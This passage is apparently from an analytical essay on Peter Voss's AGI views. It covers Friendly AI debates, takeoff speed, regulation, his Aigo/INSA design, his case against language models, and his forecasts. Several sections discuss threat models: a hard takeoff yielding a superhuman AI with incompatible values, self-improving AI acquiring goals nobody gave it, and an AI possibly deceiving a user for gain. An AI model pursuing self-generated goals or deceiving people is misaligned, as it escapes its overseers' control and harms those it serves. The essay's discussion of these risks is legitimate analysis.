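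Yudkowsky later wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that he worried researchers with only a shallow understanding would build an AI that could improve itself. Its haphazard changes to itself would increase its abilities but might also shift its values. Eventually it would be able to improve itself without such accidents, and it would then permanently preserve whatever values it had. Yudkowsky wanted designers to understand the problem deeply enough to prevent this drift from the start.

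In May 2003 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard criticized the guidelines on different grounds, and an argument followed on the SL4 mailing list. Hibbard wanted developers to give an AI simple initial values based on human happiness and make sure its learning and reasoning were accurate. Schoon (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute), replied that an AI that followed such values without understanding the reasons for them might drug everyone into bliss. Schoon wanted an AI that could work out its values again from basic principles as it and the world changed.

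Schoon also agreed with Yudkowsky that people who can't find a way to ensure this should not try to build a mind at all, and named Goertzel and Voss as opponents of that view. Schoon suggested that they might disagree about when to work on Friendliness, not whether to. This is a brief description by an opponent, but it fits Voss's career, since he was building a system while the institute was still writing about how to make one safe.

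The case for building first was reasonable. Safety rules for a machine that nobody knows how to make may prove useless, and developers learn a great deal from early systems that are too weak to do much damage. Yudkowsky's side could answer that developers might not know when their systems had become strong enough to do serious damage.

Voss and Yudkowsky both wanted a machine that could reason about morality instead of obeying a fixed list of rules. But Yudkowsky thought designers had to build in a concern for people before that reasoning could lead to good results, whereas Voss thought rationality would make the machine virtuous.

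The participants also disagreed about *takeoff*, the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) quotes Ben Goertzel's view that the key division was between people who thought a hard, or very fast, takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected true AI to arrive gradually. In 2010 Goertzel summarised the institute's argument that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff, which will probably produce a superhuman system whose values are not compatible enough with ours to keep humans around. He accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises, but rejected the premises.

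### A takeoff of months

Voss is in a more awkward position than Goertzel because he expects a fast takeoff. In the lecture he predicts a "firm take-off", in which an AGI transforms itself over months, and rejects the idea that this could happen within 24 hours or would take 20 to 50 years. Once an AGI is ready to learn by itself, he says, it will study, become a very good programmer and improve its own design. Unlike people, it will have its own blueprints to work from. He expects only practical limits, such as the time needed to improve hardware and redesign systems, to slow it down.

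Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need a faster takeoff. He says in *What I Think, If Not Why* that a two-year takeoff would still support it, because two years is a very long time for a computer. A processor that performs two billion steps a second completes about 10<sup>17</sup> sequential steps in two years, and about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> in six months. Voss therefore accepts a takeoff fast enough for Yudkowsky's argument, and has to rest his optimism almost entirely on what the AGI will value.

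A takeoff this short strengthens the case for preparing beforehand. In a 2010 comment on the forum post *Advice for AI makers*, Yudkowsky called Friendly AI a "multi-genius-decade sized problem". If the necessary research takes even ten years, a developer who waits for a six-month takeoff to begin will have a twentieth of the time required. The main objections are that early research can't help or that nobody will need it. Voss mostly argues the second, on the grounds that the machine will be rational.

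A gradual takeoff would at least let people see whether successive systems became more honest as they became more intelligent, and stop if they didn't. With only months available, people might not learn that Voss was wrong until it was too late to do much about it. He did see some need to prepare. In 2005 he told his audience that his company had a core group of advisers trying to think ahead and guide the technology. But a few advisers to the developer are a small precaution against a mistake that could affect everyone.

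### Regulation and pauses

Voss also doubts that governments could control AGI. He says in the lecture that it will advance much faster than the legal system can respond. He expects people to be frightened of other people's AGIs, and thinks a government might try to ban ordinary citizens from having the technology while keeping it for itself. He thinks the government would have no time to do this and no practical way to enforce the ban, because too many people around the world already have the essential knowledge.

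His opponents at the Singularity Institute were hardly more hopeful about regulation. *Creating Friendly AI* predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", as quoted in Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). Hibbard considered this a fundamental error because he thought safe AI depended on the political process.

By 2023 many people in the field were asking for public action. That March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. In May, a statement from the Center for AI Safety put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Voss's 2005 arguments would count against both. If nobody can prevent AGI, a pause only delays the more law-abiding developers, and if AGIs are benevolent by nature,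 the extinction statement warns of the wrong danger.

Voss's claim that law will be too slow depended partly on his forecast that AGI would arrive within three to six years, but legislators have since had more than twenty. His claim that nobody could enforce a ban is weaker for the largest language models, because training them takes enormous data centres that governments can find and inspect. Voss says his own approach will need far less computing power. If he is right, his kind of AGI would be much harder to regulate, and a government that waited until someone had built it would have very few ways to stop people from misusing it.

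## His design for AGI, his case against language models, and his forecasts

Voss's belief that AGI will need little computing power goes back to the first design he published. In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), a chapter for the book that popularised the term AGI, he described a prototype running on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory. He argued that existing hardware and software were good enough for practical AGI, given the right design. In 2023 he updated the design in two papers with Mlađan Jovanović of Singidunum University in Belgrade.

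### What general intelligence requires

Voss judges a system far more by how well it acquires knowledge than by how much it already has. In 2002 his example of the wrong approach was Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts. He doubted that facts about cats and dogs could mean much to a computer that had never seen or dealt with an animal.

Voss wants an AGI to form its own concepts from what it senses. He treats a concept as a set of ranges within which a thing's features can vary. Dogs, for example, range from tiny to enormous and have short or long fur, but their other features vary much less. This resembles Ayn Rand's theory that people form a concept by noticing which attributes things share and ignoring the exact measurements. Voss cites her *Introduction to Objectivist Epistemology* as an influence, so both his AGI design and his ethics draw partly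 on her philosophy.

In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) add that an AGI must learn in real time, sometimes from a single example, and fit each new fact into what it already knows. It must interpret input in context, keep both long-term and short-term memory, and revise its beliefs when earlier information proves wrong. It also needs metacognition, including signals such as surprise, boredom and confusion. Confusion, for instance, could prompt it to stop and ask a question.

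Voss and Jovanović think an AGI wouldn't need good eyes or hands and could manage with a computer screen, some text or sound, a mouse and a keyboard. They mention Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed.

These requirements are sensible for a machine meant to replace an office worker, but it is harder to show that every intelligent machine must meet them. Voss argued in 2002 against copying the brain, saying that building planes is much easier than reverse-engineering birds. A defender of language models could use the same comparison against him, since a machine might reach human ability without learning the way people do.

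### How the Aigo design works

Information enters through what Voss calls probes, which can connect the system to a camera, a microphone, a keyboard or a database. A probe picks out features and turns them into a vector, or list of numbers. A bouncing ball, for example, is represented by values for the height, speed and frequency of its bounces. The system controls where its probes are directed and how much detail they capture, because the world contains far more detail than the system could process.

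The system then compares the new vector with its stored patterns, each of which has a tolerance. Suppose it has stored a bounce of 50 centimetres with a tolerance of 5. A bounce of 53 centimetres matches that pattern and moves the stored value slightly towards 53, which Voss calls "nudging". A bounce of 80 centimetres becomes a new pattern. The system later deletes patterns that turn out to be unimportant.

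Links join patterns that occur together, follow one another or are close together in space. Higher levels of the network group these patterns, so that several views of one animal lead to "Rover", "Rover" to "dog", and "dog" to "animal". This network, or *knowledge graph*, is the system's long-term memory. When the system uses one item, it partly activates the items linked to it, and whatever is currently active serves as short-term memory. If a conversation has been about rivers, for example, "bank" should activate the river meaning before the financial one.

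New facts change the graph immediately. In one of the company's examples, the system learns that Tina wants a dog and a cat, then that she only wants a cat. It should keep Tina's link to the cat and cancel her link to the dog, without any retraining. According to Earley Information Science, Voss also thinks the graph must be able to hold contradictions.

To answer a question about which pet Tina wants, the system has to parse the question, find Tina in the graph, follow the relevant link and put the result into words. Voss and Jovanović describe this last stage only in general terms, and Voss left some algorithms out of the 2002 chapter because they were proprietary, so other researchers can't rebuild the system from the papers to check it.

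All this requires very fast access to the graph, so the company built its own graph database and keeps it in the computer's memory. Voss and Jovanović report that it found a node a million times in 0.45 seconds, compared with 747 seconds for Neo4j, a commercial graph database. That is a large advantage in lookup speed, but it doesn't show that the concepts stored in the graph are good.

Voss now calls the design *Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture*, or INSA. "Neuro" refers to fuzzy pattern matching, which he compares to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, automatic "System 1". "Symbolic" refers to language and step-by-step logic, which he compares to the slower "System 2". He told Boom Room that the two must share the same stored knowledge because people switch between them constantly. Simply attaching a logic program to a language model would not give the two this shared knowledge.

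### What the company has built

Aigo.ai's 2023 system fell well short of this design. According to *Concepts is All You Need*, early prototypes had used simulated vision, sound and touch, but the current version no longer supported several kinds of input or had built-in low-level vectors. It also still relied on rules that programmers had written. By Voss's standards, it lacked much of what would connect its concepts to the world.

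Commercial work probably explains much of this. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) warn of a "Narrow AI trap", in which pressure for quick results leads developers to solve a problem with their own intelligence instead of making the machine intelligent. Voss told Boom Room about a very similar problem. Preparing the system for 1-800-Flowers took several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work because staff had to enter business rules and other knowledge by hand.

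Voss says his team has since removed this handcrafted knowledge and is teaching the system in stages, as one would teach a child of three, then four, then five. About half the staff are what he calls "AI psychologists", with backgrounds in subjects such as linguistics and education, who write the lessons and the tests. When the team improves the algorithms, it retrains the system from scratch, which takes between minutes and a couple of hours on a single computer. That is very little computing power, but it also suggests that the system hasn't yet learned much. The important question is whether the method still works with an adult's knowledge, and testing that would require a much larger system.

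The best published evidence for the design is a test the company ran at the end of August 2023. The company gave 419 simple statements to Aigo, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, then asked each system 737 questions. Aigo started with only a few thousand general concepts, such as "person" and "red". An answer counted as correct if it was relevant, grammatical and based on the right information.

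Aigo scored 88.89%, Claude 2 scored 35.33%, and GPT-4 scored less than 1%. GPT-4's score probably has little to do with reasoning. That version could take in only 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, at a time, so in a single long conversation the questions and answers would soon have pushed out the original statements. Claude 2 could take in 100,000 tokens, so its low score is better evidence for Voss.

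However, the company tested its own product on the kind of task it had built the product to do. Voss and Jovanović recommend in the same paper that an outside party design such tests, so that developers don't just measure what their system can already do. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 737, so the company may have given part marks or made a small arithmetical mistake. The test suggests that Aigo could remember and update simple facts better than two language models from 2023. It isn't evidence that Aigo was close to AGI, and both competitors are now long out of date.

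### The case against language models

Voss's main objection to LLMs is that they stop learning when their training ends, while his definition of AGI requires learning in real time. In *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, Voss accepts that an LLM can use the text in its context window and look up documents. But neither method permanently changes the model, and Voss thinks neither integrates new information well enough for the model to use it reliably.

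He attributes the problem to backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, which works backwards from an error to adjust the connections that caused it. Voss says it inherently requires training in large batches, but a developer can use it to adjust a network after a single example. The difficulty is that the adjustment may damage what the network already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Voss told Boom Room that he had co-authored a review of over 200 papers on attempts to make LLMs learn incrementally, and concluded that it can't be done. The failure of those attempts shows that the problem is hard, but doesn't prove that it can't be solved.

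His second objection is unreliability. If an LLM gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, he points out, it will complete an eight-step task only 66% of the time, since 0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.66. This assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it corrected four out of five of its errors, it would get 99% of steps right and complete the task 92% of the time. Very long tasks would still be a problem, because even at 99% it would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

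Voss also objects to the amount of data and power that LLMs use. He says a child learns language and reasoning from a few million words, whereas an LLM needs trillions, and that the brain runs on 20 watts, "not 20 gigawatt". The data comparison is good, and is the strongest reason to think that a much more efficient method exists. The power comparison is misleading because data centres serve a great many people, while a brain serves only one. Twenty gigawatts shared among a billion users would be 20 watts each.

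He thinks the large laboratories persist with LLMs mainly because of money. He told Boom Room that their leaders admit AGI must learn continually, but can't admit that LLMs never will because doing so would jeopardize their next funding round. Keen On America reports that he calls the boom a classic economic mania. He may be right about the incentives, but he is also seeking investors, so money may influence his claims too.

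### What language models could do by late 2026

Later results have weakened some of these objections. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović say that LLMs "fundamentally lack robust reasoning" because they work by correlation. The AGI Society, which runs the annual AGI conference, lists a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in its assessment *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, a stronger internal model generated the proof and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. It is hard to see how a system without robust reasoning could do so well at research-level mathematics.

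ARC-AGI-3 is an even better test of Voss's argument, because it measures learning. The non-profit ARC Prize puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar environment with no instructions in ordinary language. The agent has to explore, work out the goal and how things behave, and plan its actions. In 2002 Voss proposed a similar test for his own prototype, which would explore a virtual maze, learn which objects helped or hindered it, and find hidden rewards.

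GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize says it aims to measure progress towards systems that acquire new skills efficiently, which is close to what Voss wants from an AGI.

The difference between the two setups partly supports Voss. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did 37 percentage points better with the adapted setup, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, so memory matters as much as he says. But the model got this benefit without a knowledge graph or a new architecture.

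Voss can fairly reply that learning a game for an hour is different from learning a job for a year. An employee remembers last month's mistakes without rereading a file about them, while a model that keeps notes hasn't changed its underlying knowledge. His objection about continual learning therefore still holds, though its practical importance depends on how much a model can do with good notes.

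His complaint about reliability also still partly holds. The AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Voss wants a machine that can do any desk job with a screen, mouse and keyboard, and an employee who failed over a quarter of such tasks would need a lot of supervision.

Voss's complaint that people use "AGI" to mean whatever suits them is better supported. He told Boom Room that the term "has been tortured to death", and mentioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that AGI would come soon but wouldn't be a big deal. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard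 of evidence. It adds that no test is generally accepted, and that researchers haven't tried several of the proposed ones on GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize warns that a perfect score on its own test, ARC-AGI-3, wouldn't prove that a system is an AGI.

Voss's own definition has a different problem. It covers how a system works as well as what it can do. If a language model could do every desk job reliably but learned only by keeping notes, he could still deny that it was an AGI. Its effects on employment, science and safety would be much the same whatever he called it.

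### The forecasts

Voss has expected AGI to arrive soon for over twenty years.

| Date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Practical AGI "in the foreseeable future" (Voss) | Too vague to score |
| December 2005 | Three to six years, by his company's projections, so between late 2008 and late 2011 (Voss) | Wrong |
| December 2005 | Less than ten years, so before the end of 2015 (Voss) | Wrong |
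| April 2014 | "[Revised] optimism", with no figure in the published summary (Danaylov) | Impossible to score from the summary |
| Probably first half of 2026 | An AI with a college graduate's knowledge of science and mathematics in about 18 months, given more funding (Boom Room) | Not due until the second half of 2027 |

Voss's 2005 forecasts were bad. In the lecture, he said that no fundamental technology remained to be invented (Voss, 2006). Nearly eighteen years later, he co-wrote a paper explaining why AGI hadn't arrived.

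He mostly blames a lack of interest and money. In 2002 he offered a caricature in which 80% of AI researchers don't believe in general intelligence, 80% of the rest don't think a human-level machine is possible any time soon, 80% of those left work on narrow projects for career or commercial reasons, and 80% of the last group have poor theories. That leaves 0.16%, or 16 people in a field of 10,000. He told Boom Room that someone could have built AGI twenty years ago, given a great deal of money.

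Lack of money must have slowed him down, but he knew his company was small when he gave the forecast in 2005. The simpler explanation is that he underestimated the problem, as John McCarthy did. Voss and Jovanović mention that McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, expected to succeed within months.

The latest forecast deserves some scepticism for the same reason. It also depends on funding, so if the date passes without a graduate-level system, Voss could attribute the delay to a lack of investment. Independent testing on a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 would be a better measure of progress. The test doesn't require wide knowledge and should suit a machine designed to learn quickly from little data.

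### What this means for the benevolence argument

Voss is predicting the character of a machine he hasn't built yet. His published results cover questions such as which pet someone named Tina wants, and they provide no evidence about whether the system would deceive her if it could gain something by doing so.

The design doesn't settle the question either. In the 2002 chapter, Voss says that an AGI's goals may be hard-wired, set from outside or "self-generated", and that it would eventually understand its own design well enough to improve it. A machine that can generate goals and rewrite itself could acquire an agenda nobody gave it, though Voss later assured his audience in Florida that this was unlikely.

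In the Boom Room interview, Voss calls true AGI inherently "hyperrational" and free of selfish drives. But he also says that developers must train it to value human flourishing, so its good conduct again depends on the people who train it.

The most capable AI systems are language models, which Voss says can never become AGI. If he is right, his argument gives no reason to think that the systems people use now will be beneficial. If language models do become AGI, the first AGIs will come from companies that he accuses of designing their systems badly and trying to get users addicted.
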